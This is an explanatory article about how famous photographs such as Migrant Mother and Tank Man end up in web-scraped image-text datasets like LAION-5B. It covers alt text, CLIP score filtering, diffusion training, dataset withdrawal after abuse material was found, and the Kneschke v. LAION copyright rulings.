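# Widely Reproduced Photographs in Web-Scraped Training Datasets such as LAION-5B

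## What image-text datasets and iconic photographs are

An image-text dataset is a large collection of pictures, each paired with text, usually the text that accompanied it on a web page. Engineers use these datasets to train computer models that recognise what a picture shows or produce new pictures from a written description. The largest datasets hold billions of entries, which software gathers from the web, and nobody looks at most of the pictures. The largest one that outsiders have been able to examine closely is LAION-5B, which a small German non-profit released in 2022.

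Some photographs appear on the web far more often than others, such as those of the marines raising a flag on Iwo Jima, Che Guevara in his beret, and the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing. How does a photograph get into a web-scraped training dataset, and do the famous ones get in? How does it affect a model if its training data contained the picture, perhaps thousands of times? How can someone outside the company that trained the model check whether the picture was there?

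### Pairs, alt text and the need for billions

Each entry in such a dataset is an image-text pair. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's illustrated investigation of LAION-5B, gives the example of a picture of a garden centre with the text "Garden center worker selling potted flower". The entry contains the picture's web address rather than the picture itself, along with the text, the width and height, and a few scores computed by software. The texts are short, averaging 67 characters in the English part of LAION-5B, according to the release announcement by Beaumont (2022), *LAION-5B*.

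The text comes from the web page's code. Each picture on a page has an image tag containing its address, and whoever builds the page can add a description to the tag, called alt text. Browsers display it when the picture fails to load, screen readers speak it aloud for people who cannot see the picture, and search engines use it for indexing. Buschek and Thorp report that under 40 per cent of web images have any alt text, and that much of it serves search engines more than blind people. Merchants on the shopping platform Shopify, for example, write it with their search ranking in mind, and one picture of sunglasses carries the text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Alt text is often a poor description of the picture, but it has the advantage of already existing in enormous quantity.

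The older way of getting labelled pictures was to pay people. ImageNet, for years the standard dataset in the field, took more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images in 22,000 categories, according to OpenAI's *CLIP* paper. A model trained on a fixed list of categories learns only those categories. Text from the web can name anything, but most things appear in it rarely. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (2022) counted the concepts in a dataset of 12 million captioned pictures. The most common, "view", occurred more than 185,000 times, while the ten-thousandth most common, "candle holder", occurred 501 times. Well over half a million concepts were rarer still.

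Models perform worse on concepts that are rare in their training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) tested models of several designs, trained on four datasets, and found that performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of times it occurred in training. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Getting a model to handle candle holders as well as it handles views takes a great deal more data of every kind, and developers have collected much larger datasets. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) traces the growth from 400 million pairs to 1.8 billion, then 6.6 billion, then 29 billion, all in private datasets.

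### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

OpenAI used the dataset of 400 million image-text pairs to train CLIP, a model it released in January 2021. LAION then used CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep in its own datasets. CLIP has two neural networks, one for pictures and one for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both networks produce lists of the same length, so one can compare a picture with a text directly.

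*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes the training procedure, which takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each picture and each text. The batch allows just over a billion combinations of one picture with one text, and only 32,768 of them are real pairs. For each picture, the procedure turns the picture's similarity to every text in the batch into probabilities, and penalises the model more when the right text gets a lower probability. It does the same for each text across the pictures. Then it adjusts both networks to make real pairs more similar and false pairs less similar. After enough batches, pictures and texts with similar content have similar embeddings.

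Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with each list treated as an arrow in space. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and a photograph of a dog in the snow became (2, 1, 2), the caption "a dog playing in snow" became (1, 2, 2), and "a red sports car" became (−2, 2, 1). The cosine for any two lists is the sum of their position-by-position products, divided by the lengths of both arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for all three lists.

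- Photograph and dog caption: (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Photograph and car caption: (2×(−2) + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 0.

A list of (4, 2, 4) would score exactly 1 against the photograph, because it points the same way and differs only in length.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and scores between a picture and its caption are usually much lower than 0.89. LAION accepted English pairs that scored 0.28 or higher, and Buschek and Thorp counted only 22,645 entries in LAION-5B with scores above 0.5, so a score of 0.3 between a picture and a text is a fairly good match. Scores between two pictures are on a different scale. For example, a photograph and a resized copy of it score close to 1.

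A search engine can use the same arithmetic. It embeds a query, compares it with the embedding of every picture in a collection, and lists the nearest pictures. When LAION's researchers searched LAION-5B for "An armchair that looks like an apple", the first result was a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair", which shares only one word with the query.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

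Most of the image generators relevant here are diffusion models, which learn from captioned pictures. For each picture, the training procedure adds random noise in a randomly chosen amount, from barely visible to total. The noisy version is a × picture + b × noise, where a shrinks and b grows as the noise gets heavier. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the noise it added. It repeats this for picture after picture, many millions of times. The caption helps most when the noise is heavy, because words such as "a dog in the snow" narrow down what the picture could show. The procedure occasionally withholds the caption so that the network also learns to estimate the noise without one.

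To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and a prompt. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the cycle repeats on the slightly cleaner result. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and the software amplifies the difference between them so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. In the experiments in *The Iconicity of the Generated Image* (van Noord and Garcia, 2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 20 steps per picture and multiplied that difference by seven. (Version 3.5 estimates a quantity closely related to the noise, but the process is broadly the same.) The software never looks up a stored photograph. After training, a picture's only trace is the sum of the small changes it made to the network's weights. For most pictures that trace is almost nothing, but a picture that appeared very often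 in training can leave enough for the model to output a near-identical version, which researchers call memorisation.

### LAION and LAION-5B

LAION stands for Large-scale AI Open Network. When The Japan Times (2023) visited, the only sign of the project was its name in pencil on the mailbox of a suburban house outside Hamburg. The house belonged to Christoph Schuhmann, a high school physics and computer science teacher who ran LAION with a small team of volunteers. They objected that every dataset behind the new models was private, so only a few companies could study how the models worked or what had gone into them.

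*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion have text too short or odd for software to assign to any language, often the names of products and places. The team took the links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and used CLIP to discard pairs whose text did not fit the picture. Buschek and Thorp estimate that looking at each picture for one second, as a full-time job, would take 781 years.

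The researchers recommended the dataset for academic research only, but commercial use soon followed. The makers of Stable Diffusion, the best-known image generator that anyone can download, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B: the English part, a selection of high-resolution pictures, and a selection that another model had rated as attractive. Buschek and Thorp report that the commercial generator Midjourney also trained partly on LAION-5B. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse among the linked pictures, and the dataset went offline. LAION now offers a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs.

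OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can search it for a given photograph. Researchers can search LAION-5B, which is why most of what they know about famous photographs in training data comes from that dataset and the models trained on it.

### What makes a photograph iconic

Journalists use "iconic" loosely, but many scholars quote a stricter definition from a book by Robert Hariman and John Louis Lucaites. *Icons, Iconicity, and Cultural Critique* (Hariman and Lucaites, 2015) restates the definition as a photograph that people widely recognise and remember, that they take to represent a historically significant event, that provokes a strong emotional response, and that reappears across a range of media, genres or topics. Many pictures meet some of these conditions but few meet all, and Hariman and Lucaites accept that the set is never quite fixed. Their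 examples include Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, the kiss in Times Square on the day of victory over Japan, and the burning Hindenburg airship.

How widely a photograph is reproduced matters most for a web-scraped dataset, and it may also be what makes the photograph iconic. In 1998 the media scholar David Perlmutter proposed six criteria for iconic photographs, three of which concern how much the media celebrated a picture, how prominently they displayed it, and how often they repeated it. In *The Computational Memorability of Iconic Images* (2022), Saleh and van Noord ran 26 iconic photographs through a neural network that predicts, from a picture's appearance alone, how likely people are to remember it. Most scored below the typical New York Times picture, and many scored low even against a general collection of everyday images. Saleh and van Noord acknowledge that 26 pictures are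 too few for firm statistics, and the network predicts memory rather than measuring it. Still, the result suggests that people remember these photographs because they have seen them repeatedly.

Even so, scholars probably overestimate how well the public knows iconic photographs. In an online survey of nearly 3,000 people in twelve countries, a majority recognised only four of 25 historical photographs prominent in the academic debate: the hijacked aeroplane flying into the World Trade Center, the astronaut on the moon, Che Guevara, and the flag on Iwo Jima.

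Perlmutter also distinguished discrete icons from generic icons. A discrete icon is one particular photograph, such as *Tank Man*, Jeff Widener's 1989 picture of the man facing the tanks. A generic icon is a type of scene that many photographers have captured many times, such as a polar bear on melting ice, with no single famous picture of it. One can check whether *Tank Man* is in LAION-5B and count the entries that show it. A search for the polar bear returns many different photographs with the same content, and although a model may well learn the scene from them, there is no one original for it to reproduce. Van Noord and Garcia restrict their study to discrete icons for this reason.

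Researchers studying iconic photographs have mostly relied on a single list. In 2019 the Dutch scholar Van der Hoeven compiled 26 photographs that the academic literature widely describes as iconic. Smits and Ros used the list in *Quantifying Iconicity in 940K Online Circulations of 26 Iconic Photographs* (2020) to trace the pictures across the web, preferring it to Wikipedia's list of important photographs because it came out of the scholarly debate. Saleh and van Noord used the same 26, as did van Noord and Garcia when they tested image generators. The list includes *Migrant Mother*; *Tank Man*; the flag on Iwo Jima; *Guerrillero heroico*, Alberto Korda's 1960 portrait of Che Guevara; Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam; Steve McCurry's *Afghan Girl* of 1984; and Nilüfer Demir's 2015 picture of the drowned boy Alan Kurdi.

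Twenty-one of the 26 photographs on the list date from before 2000, and van Noord and Garcia describe the selection as predominantly US-centric. It contains one picture from Chile and one from Japan, and its only picture from India is a portrait of Gandhi by an American. Later studies' findings about famous photographs in training data apply mostly to twentieth-century news pictures that the English-speaking press made famous. The results might be quite different for a photograph that is iconic only in Brazil or Indonesia.

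## How LAION-5B was assembled from a web crawl

LAION used software to select the photographs in LAION-5B from billions of web pages. The software evaluated each copy of a picture separately, so Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother* could enter the dataset from one page and be rejected from another. For example, a history teacher's web page about the Great Depression might include the photograph as an 85 KB file, 800 pixels wide and 1,000 high, with the alt text "Migrant Mother by Dorothea Lange, 1936".

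### From the web page to the downloaded picture

Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. When LAION built its dataset, each snapshot covered around 3 billion pages and took up more than 300 terabytes, according to Schuhmann and colleagues. Common Crawl stores the HTML of web pages but not their images, so its archive would hold the teacher's text and the image tag, but not the Lange file.

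The copy could already be excluded at this stage, because Common Crawl does not reach every page and obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to tell crawlers to keep away. LAION ran its collection from September 2021 to January 2022, so a page that the teacher put up in the summer of 2022 was too late to be included.

LAION's software then read Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page without the rest of the code, and kept the image tags that had alt text. This step probably excluded more copies of famous photographs than any later rule about content, since most pictures on the web have no alt text. The teacher's copy passes, but it would have failed if the teacher had left the description blank or put the photograph inside a PDF worksheet, where there is no image tag to read.

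Next, a Google program called CLD3 labelled each text as English, another language, or no clear language. This step removed no pictures, but the label determined which threshold applied to each pair later. The program made many mistakes. Buschek and Thorp found 34 million captions labelled as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, and most of the ones they looked at were in English or some other language. Half of the teacher's caption consists of names, so it could easily have been labelled "no clear language".

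LAION downloaded the images only after collecting their addresses. It kept about 500 million addresses at a time in a database, and roughly 300 small rented machines, each with one gigabyte of memory, downloaded the images in batches of 10,000. Each batch took ten to fifteen minutes. If a site was down that day or the file had moved, that copy of the image was left out of the dataset.

The software also discarded entries with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. The text "Lange" would have been just long enough. A thumbnail of the photograph in the site's menu might well be smaller than 5 KB. LAION also removed very large files and files that were possibly malicious or redundant, though many duplicates remained.

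### The CLIP threshold

The last major filter used CLIP to score how well each text matched its image. LAION removed English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. For all other texts, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. If the teacher's pair scored 0.33, it would pass. The same photograph with the alt text "Week 6 homework" would probably fail, because the picture has little to do with homework.

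Schuhmann and colleagues report that this step removed around 90 per cent of 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion. CLIP probably rejected a smaller share than that, because the 50 billion seems to count links rather than downloaded pictures. At the speed given above, 300 machines would need between 116 and 174 days for 50 billion links, which fits the five months that the collection took. Many of those links must have failed. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe a similar collection in *DataComp*, for which they tried to download about 40 billion pictures and got 16.8 billion, or 42 per cent. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* that a threshold of 0.281, with the same version of CLIP, keeps the best-scoring 30 per cent of pairs in that collection. At the same rates, LAION would have kept 12.6 per cent of its links (42 per cent of 30 per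 cent), and it kept 11.7 per cent. The two collections differ in other ways and the match is rough, but a picture that LAION did download probably had closer to a one-in-three chance of passing the filter than a one-in-ten chance.

For each pair that passed, LAION published the following:

- an identification number;
- the web address of the picture file;
- the text, here "Migrant Mother by Dorothea Lange, 1936";
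- the language that CLD3 had assigned;
- the width and height in pixels;
- the cosine similarity between picture and text, here 0.33;
- the estimated probability that the picture carries a watermark;
- the estimated probability that it is pornographic or sexualised.

LAION-5B includes two scores for users of the dataset, which estimate how likely each image is to have a watermark or contain unsafe content. LAION tried to remove illegal images but kept other images with high scores so that researchers could study them. A news agency's watermarked preview of *Migrant Mother* could therefore stay in the dataset. No field records the photographer, the date or the page on which the picture appeared.

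No step checked whether the page had a right to show the picture, either. The Decoder, in *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, described an artist who goes by the name Lapine. In 2022 she searched LAION-5B for her own face and found two photographs a doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. The form she had signed allowed their use only in her own records. The doctor died in 2018, and she assumes that somebody then stole the pictures and put them online. From there they went through the same steps as the teacher's copy.

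### What gets a high score

A pair scores well when the text names something that CLIP already connects with the picture, so scores depend partly on CLIP's training data. OpenAI gathered that data by searching for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Radford and colleagues drew many of the queries from English Wikipedia, including its common words and the titles of frequently searched articles. *Migrant Mother* has its own article, and the title may well have been one of the queries. If so, CLIP learned from pairs that put the title next to the photograph. A caption with the title and photographer of a forgotten picture from the same year would be just as accurate, but CLIP would be unlikely to score it highly.

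Hong and colleagues suspect that filtering with CLIP in effect reproduces the mix of data OpenAI trained CLIP on. They cannot confirm this because OpenAI has never released that data.

Words printed in a picture also raise the score. In the pairs Buschek and Thorp looked at above 0.46, most of the pictures contained text that matched the alt text. A book cover or poster with "Migrant Mother" printed under the photograph would probably score higher than the photograph alone.

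Most pairs score far below that. Buschek and Thorp found that 16 per cent of LAION-5B lies within 0.01 of the threshold, so raising it by that much would have removed 937 million pairs. For many copies of a photograph, then, a word or two in the caption determined whether they were included. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small version of CLIP, because the larger ones had not been released when they began, and that it probably let through unrelated pairs and removed some good ones.

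Hong and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of filter on 12.8 million pairs from the *DataComp* collection. They used a larger version of CLIP and set the threshold so that 30 per cent of all pairs passed. Among pairs with English text, 48 per cent passed. The sites with the highest pass rates were mostly stock-photo agencies and online shops. Well-known news sites also had above-average rates, especially American and British ones, while many of the news sites with the lowest rates were from outside the West. News and media sites as a whole were slightly below average, perhaps because that category includes many smaller outlets. A copy of *Migrant Mother* in the New York Times would therefore have been more likely to pass than the same picture in a newspaper from a non-Western country.

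Some of that difference may come from the websites rather than CLIP, since large Western publishers may write better alt text, and Hong and colleagues say that their method cannot separate the two. Either way, groups that were already scarce often became scarcer. In a sample of pictures with a single face, for instance, those that face-recognition software labelled as male outnumbered those labelled as female by 42 per cent before filtering and by 64 per cent afterwards.

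### Which sites supply the pictures

The largest source in LAION-5B is Pinterest, where people collect pictures they have found elsewhere. Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million pairs from it, about one in forty. Shopify's online shops supplied 140 million and SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations, 72 million. Together the three make up about 6 per cent of the dataset, and the rest comes from a very large number of smaller sources.

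Pictures on these sites usually have alt text, unlike those on many other sites that host a lot of pictures. Pinterest generates the captions on its pages from alt text, so its users learned to write some. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with the words on the slide. A famous photograph can therefore also enter the dataset as part of a slide, and many history lessons include slides with *Migrant Mother* on them. The entry would then show the whole slide, including its headings and bullet points.

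Selecting a subset of LAION-5B changes the mix of source websites. Willison, in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, put 12,096,835 entries online in a searchable database. They came from a subset that software had selected for attractive pictures, much like the material used in the last stages of Stable Diffusion's training. Pinterest supplied 8.5 per cent of those pictures, more than three times its share of LAION-5B, and just 100 web domains supplied 47 per cent.

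Pinterest and the blogging platform WordPress supply many of the entries in such datasets because they have so many candidate pairs, although Hong and colleagues point out that pairs from some other sites pass more often. Most image addresses are also fairly new. Hong and colleagues looked up a million of them in the Internet Archive, which had a record of 23 per cent. Nearly all of those first appeared there within the previous ten years, so a photograph from 1936 gets into the dataset through pages made in the 2010s.

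### Other datasets from the same crawl

LAION-5B was neither the first nor the largest public dataset of this kind. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes its predecessor, which was built from Common Crawl in nearly the same way but kept only English pairs with a score of at least 0.3. The team chose that threshold by looking at examples, and LAION called it a good rule of thumb at the time. For LAION-5B, according to Buschek and Thorp, the team instead trained a model on samples and compared its results on standard tests. LAION-400M also recorded whether a picture had a Creative Commons licence, which the published fields of LAION-5B leave out.

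The Korean company Kakao Brain built COYO-700M from about 10 billion image-text pairs that Common Crawl had archived between October 2020 and August 2021. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) puts the result at 747 million pairs. Kakao Brain removed duplicate pairs and texts with obscene words but, unlike LAION, did not reject pairs for a low CLIP score. It published the scores instead, so that users could set their own threshold. They run from −0.05 to 0.53 in the data table on Hugging Face's *coyo 700m* page. One entry has a plausible caption, "Olive oil infused with Tuscany herbs", but its score of 0.199 is low enough that LAION would have rejected it.

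The shortest texts in that table have three words and the smallest pictures are 200 pixels across. The teacher's photograph captioned "Week 6 homework" would meet both limits, so COYO-700M could contain a copy that LAION-5B rejected.

Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool, the largest of these datasets, to let researchers test different filters on the same material. They extracted about 88 billion pairs from every Common Crawl snapshot between 2014 and 2022, shuffled them and tried to download 40 billion, of which 16.8 billion succeeded. Removing unsafe material and pictures that also appear in standard tests left 13.1 billion, and they kept a random 12.8 billion of those. They never tried to download more than half of the original pairs, so whether a particular copy of a photograph is in CommonPool depends a good deal on chance.

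| Dataset | Source | Rule on CLIP scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Common Crawl | 0.3 or higher, English only | 413 million |
| LAION-5B | Common Crawl | 0.28 or higher for English, 0.26 for the rest | 5.85 billion |
| COYO-700M | Common Crawl, 2020–2021 | none, scores published | 747 million |
| CommonPool | Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | none, scores published | 12.8 billion |
| DataComp-1B | CommonPool | CLIP scores combined with a second filter | 1.4 billion |

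To protect people's privacy, Gadre and colleagues also ran a face detector over the pictures in CommonPool and blurred every face it found. They saw little effect on the models they trained. The blurring matters for news photographs, though, because a blurred copy of *Migrant Mother* would still show the tent, the ragged sleeve and the two children turned away, but not the mother's expression.

Gadre and colleagues found that a smaller, more strictly filtered dataset can produce a better model than a larger one. They compared how well CLIP models of the same size, trained on the same number of examples, sorted images into ImageNet's categories. The model trained on DataComp-1B got 79.2 per cent right, against 73.1 per cent for one trained on the 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-5B. Developers therefore have a good reason to discard most of what they collect, and a photograph's presence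 in the raw crawl is fairly weak evidence that a model trained on it.

### Private datasets and the move to video

LAION's datasets are still the usual substitute for the data that OpenAI kept private, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the largest private datasets at 100 billion image-text pairs or more, at least 17 times the size of LAION-5B. They also cite evidence that adding more web pictures now brings smaller gains on standard benchmarks, which is one reason to look for pictures elsewhere.

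LAION's Big Video Dataset of August 2026 also starts from Common Crawl. The team searched the same kind of metadata files as before, in every snapshot available up to March 2024, but looked for links to videos. It found 4.7 billion candidates and kept the 1.3 billion that led to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. Using about 2,000 virtual servers, it tried to download 130 million videos and succeeded with 80 million, totaling 13.5 million hours. Video platforms often restrict bulk downloads, and the team sent its requests through a network of home internet connections. Hochlehnert and colleagues release the dataset for research only, on the project's web page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*.

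Part of the dataset consists of still frames from randomly chosen videos. Software picked frames where the scene changed, skipped black ones and stopped at about 300 million. A model then wrote a caption for each frame. This process uses neither alt text nor a CLIP threshold. If a documentary about the Depression cuts to *Migrant Mother*, the photograph can enter the dataset without anyone having described it on a web page.

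The video frames are quite unlike ordinary web pictures. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared samples of 100,000 images using a measure that is close to zero when two collections have similar embeddings. Two samples from Re-LAION-5B, the revised version of LAION-5B, scored 0.16, while a sample from Re-LAION-5B and one of video frames scored 33.92.

The captions differ too, and for a famous photograph that may matter more. After 300 million examples, a small CLIP model trained on the frames sorted 24 per cent of ImageNet pictures into the right category, against 44 per cent for one trained on Re-LAION-5B. The model trained on the frames was better at matching pictures with descriptions of everyday scenes, placing the right picture among its first five results 56 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the style of the captions, which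 suit general description better than exact labels. A frame of *Migrant Mother* might well get a caption about a worried woman with two children, and a model trained on that pair would not learn the photograph's name.

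## What it means for a photograph to be in a dataset of links

LAION-5B contains addresses and captions but no pictures, so people who say that *Migrant Mother* is "in" the dataset can mean quite different things. There are four senses of inclusion, and each needs its own evidence:

- Crawled: Common Crawl archived a web page that displays the photograph.
- Listed: the published dataset has an entry with the address of a file that shows the photograph.
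- Downloaded: a particular developer fetched the file from that address.
- Trained on: the developer's training procedure used the file to adjust a model's weights.

A copy can reach any of these steps without reaching the next. The history teacher's page could be in Common Crawl's archive but have no entry in LAION-5B because the copy failed one of LAION's filters. The two later steps depend on what each developer did with the list, which the list does not record.

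### Dead links

Every address in LAION-5B worked when LAION's software downloaded the picture to check it. If the teacher later changes jobs and the school deletes the page, the entry keeps its caption and its score of 0.33, but the address no longer works. A site owner can also put a different picture at the same address, and a developer who downloads it after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

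Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that their download of LAION-400M held 377 million images because some links were missing or broken. That is 6 per cent less than the 400 million they give as the full size, and 9 per cent less than LAION's own count of 413 million. LAION had released the list about two years earlier.

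The loss is much smaller than the 58 per cent that Gadre and colleagues lost when they built CommonPool, probably because LAION had already tried every link on its list. But links keep failing, so anyone who downloads from an old list will probably lose more than 9 per cent. Two developers who download from the same list a few years apart will end up with different sets of pictures.

### From the download to the training run

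A developer who has the file may still leave it out of training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed exact duplicates, near duplicates and pictures with very similar content from their 377 million images, then trained their baseline model on the remaining 199 million with hardly any loss of accuracy. They then cut the set to 100 million by dropping the pictures that least resembled six standard sets of test images, and a model trained on the remainder did roughly as well. The tests consist mostly of pictures of animals and everyday objects, so the second cut might well have removed a documentary portrait from 1936.

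Stable Diffusion is a harder case because the published counts of its training pictures disagree. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which tested version 1.4, gives the number as 160 million. But the developers first trained on the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion pairs, and then, according to the model card published with the model, on a high-resolution selection of 170 million. The 160 million figure probably counts only the selection used in the later stages, which the developers had limited to attractive pictures that were large enough and had no watermark.

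The larger number is also misleading, because the model cannot have been trained on the whole English part. The model card lists 237,000 training steps on it, with 2,048 pictures in each step. That is about 485 million pictures, or 21 per cent of 2.32 billion. If the developers drew pictures at random, the teacher's copy had about a one-in-five chance of being drawn. At 800 by 1,000 pixels, it was too small for the high-resolution selection, which required at least 1,024 pixels in each direction. It was large enough for the selection of attractive pictures, where inclusion depended on the score another model gave it for looks.

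Stable Diffusion trained on LAION-5B, but any single entry often had a low chance of being used. A model can also learn a photograph from another source, such as a licensed picture archive, so a photograph's absence from LAION-5B does not prove that the model was not trained on it.

### One photograph, many files

So far the question has been about one copy of *Migrant Mother*. The work itself is the picture that Lange's camera recorded in 1936. Its files include museum scans, thumbnails, newspaper versions and the teacher's 85 KB copy, and each has its own address and its own chance of passing the steps above. The photograph is listed if at least one of its files is listed, and the same rule applies to the other three senses.

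It is less obvious which files show the photograph. A workable rule is that a file must still show, recognisably, what the camera recorded at that moment, even if people have since removed or added parts.

A cropped copy counts as the photograph if the photograph is still recognisable. The famous version of *Guerrillero heroico* is itself a crop of Korda's full frame, which also shows a palm tree and another man's profile, so a rule that excluded crops would exclude it. A patch of tent canvas from *Migrant Mother* would not count, even though it comes from the same negative, because nobody could recognise the photograph from it.

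A colourised version also counts, because the faces, folds and shadows still come from the negative and only the colours are guessed. So does a meme that prints a joke across the photograph. If someone pastes giant rubber ducks over the tanks in *Tank Man*, the file still shows the man and the road from Widener's photograph. A meme that redraws the photograph as a cartoon does not count.

A book cover that includes the photograph counts as a copy of it, but a model learns less about the photograph from the cover. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works with 512 by 512 pixel images. If the photograph fills a quarter of a square cover, it is 256 pixels across, with the title and the author's name around it. A model trained on many copies of this cover would be more likely to learn the cover than the photograph.

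A restaging of "Migrant Mother" does not count as the original photograph, however carefully the actress copies the hand at the cheek, because another camera recorded another moment. The same is true of pictures that other photographers took of the man and the tanks from the same hotel. Captions on such pictures can be misleading, because a restaging may well be captioned "Migrant Mother", which would teach a model to connect the title with a different picture.

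A painting after the photograph also fails the rule, though the rule is hardest to accept in this case. Many people know Che Guevara's face from the two-tone poster that the Irish artist Jim Fitzpatrick made from Korda's photograph in 1968. The poster keeps the beret, the hair and the upward gaze, but none of the tones that Korda's camera recorded. A model trained on the poster but not the photograph could produce something that most viewers would take for a version of the photograph. Such derived works are therefore worth counting separately when searching a dataset.

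Software that looks for copies cannot apply this rule directly. Comparing files bit by bit misses even a resized version. Nasr and colleagues compare two pictures pixel by pixel. They square the difference at each pixel, average the squares and take the square root, which gives a distance between 0 and 1. This works for resized files once they are restored to the same size, but it does badly with crops. For example, shifting a strip of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 by one pixel can give 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel then differs by 1, so the distance is 1, the largest possible, although the two strips look nearly the same.

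Embeddings work better despite such changes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used them to search LAION-400M for near duplicates, defined as pictures that are the same up to small shifts or crops. They found one for 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of drawings. But a good restaging may also have an embedding close to the original's, so a person still has to check the results.

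The distinction between a photograph and its subject applies to a model's output too. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable image of him. They did not count it as a copy of a training image because its four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away on the pixel scale.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The published list has also changed over time. A report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory led LAION to take the dataset offline in December 2023. Thiel listed 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed more than a thousand. With the dataset offline, the public search tools stopped working too.

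By withdrawing the dataset, LAION stopped distributing a list of addresses. This did not affect the files at those addresses or any copies of the list or pictures that people had already downloaded. Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the pictures, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images. Whether a developer was breaking the law thus depended on whether they had downloaded the files.

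Deleting the links did not change the weights of models that had already trained on the pictures. A developer who wanted a model without those pictures would have to retrain it on cleaned data or try to suppress what it had learned.

In August 2024 LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford team. Those removals explain almost none of the difference in size between the two datasets, because the new one has over 300 million fewer pairs. An entry for *Migrant Mother* could therefore be missing from Re-LAION-5B even if it was in the version that developers used in 2022. The old list is the relevant one for a model trained before the withdrawal.

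### Kneschke v. LAION

One lawsuit has depended on the difference between publishing a link to a picture and copying the picture. In April 2023 the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION answered that it "only maintains a database containing links to image files". This accurately described the published list, but to make the list LAION had to download each picture and compare it with its caption. Kneschke sued over the download of one photograph.

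LG Hamburg (2024), a judgment of the city's regional court, describes how, in the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded a preview of the picture from the website of the agency that sold it. The preview carried the agency's watermark, and the agency's terms of use had prohibited automated scraping of the site since at least January 2021. The parties disputed whether LAION later deleted the file.

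The judges had to decide whether this file was Kneschke's photograph. They looked at the raw data on his laptop and had no doubt that he had taken the picture. They reasoned that the agency had made an altered version by adding the watermark, and that using that version still required his consent. They concluded that LAION had copied his photograph, even though it had never used the original file.

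LAION accepted that the download was legally a copy but argued that German copyright law permitted it, partly under an exception for temporary copies that are fleeting or incidental to a technical process. The court held that this exception did not apply. The copy was not fleeting, because LAION had not said how long it kept the file, and any deletion happened because LAION had deliberately programmed the process that way. The download was not incidental either, because LAION fetched the pictures specifically to analyse them.

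LAION won under a different exception, which covers copies made for text and data mining in scientific research. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information. A more general exception allows copying for text and data mining for any purpose, unless the rightholder has reserved the right. The regional court doubted that LAION could rely on the general exception but did not decide the question.

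Kneschke appealed, and in December 2025 the higher regional court dismissed the appeal on both grounds. According to Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court counted the agency's ban as Kneschke's own reservation because he had used the agency to sell his pictures, but the law requires a reservation for online works to be machine-readable. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a press release from the Federal Court of Justice, adds that Kneschke had not shown that a ban written in ordinary language met this condition in 2021. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) notes that the two Hamburg courts differed on this question.

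The appeal judges also held that LAION was carrying out text and data mining when it checked whether pictures matched their descriptions, because the check itself yielded information. It did not matter whether training a model later would also qualify. The judges regarded creating the dataset as applied research. Commercial developers could also use it, but no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

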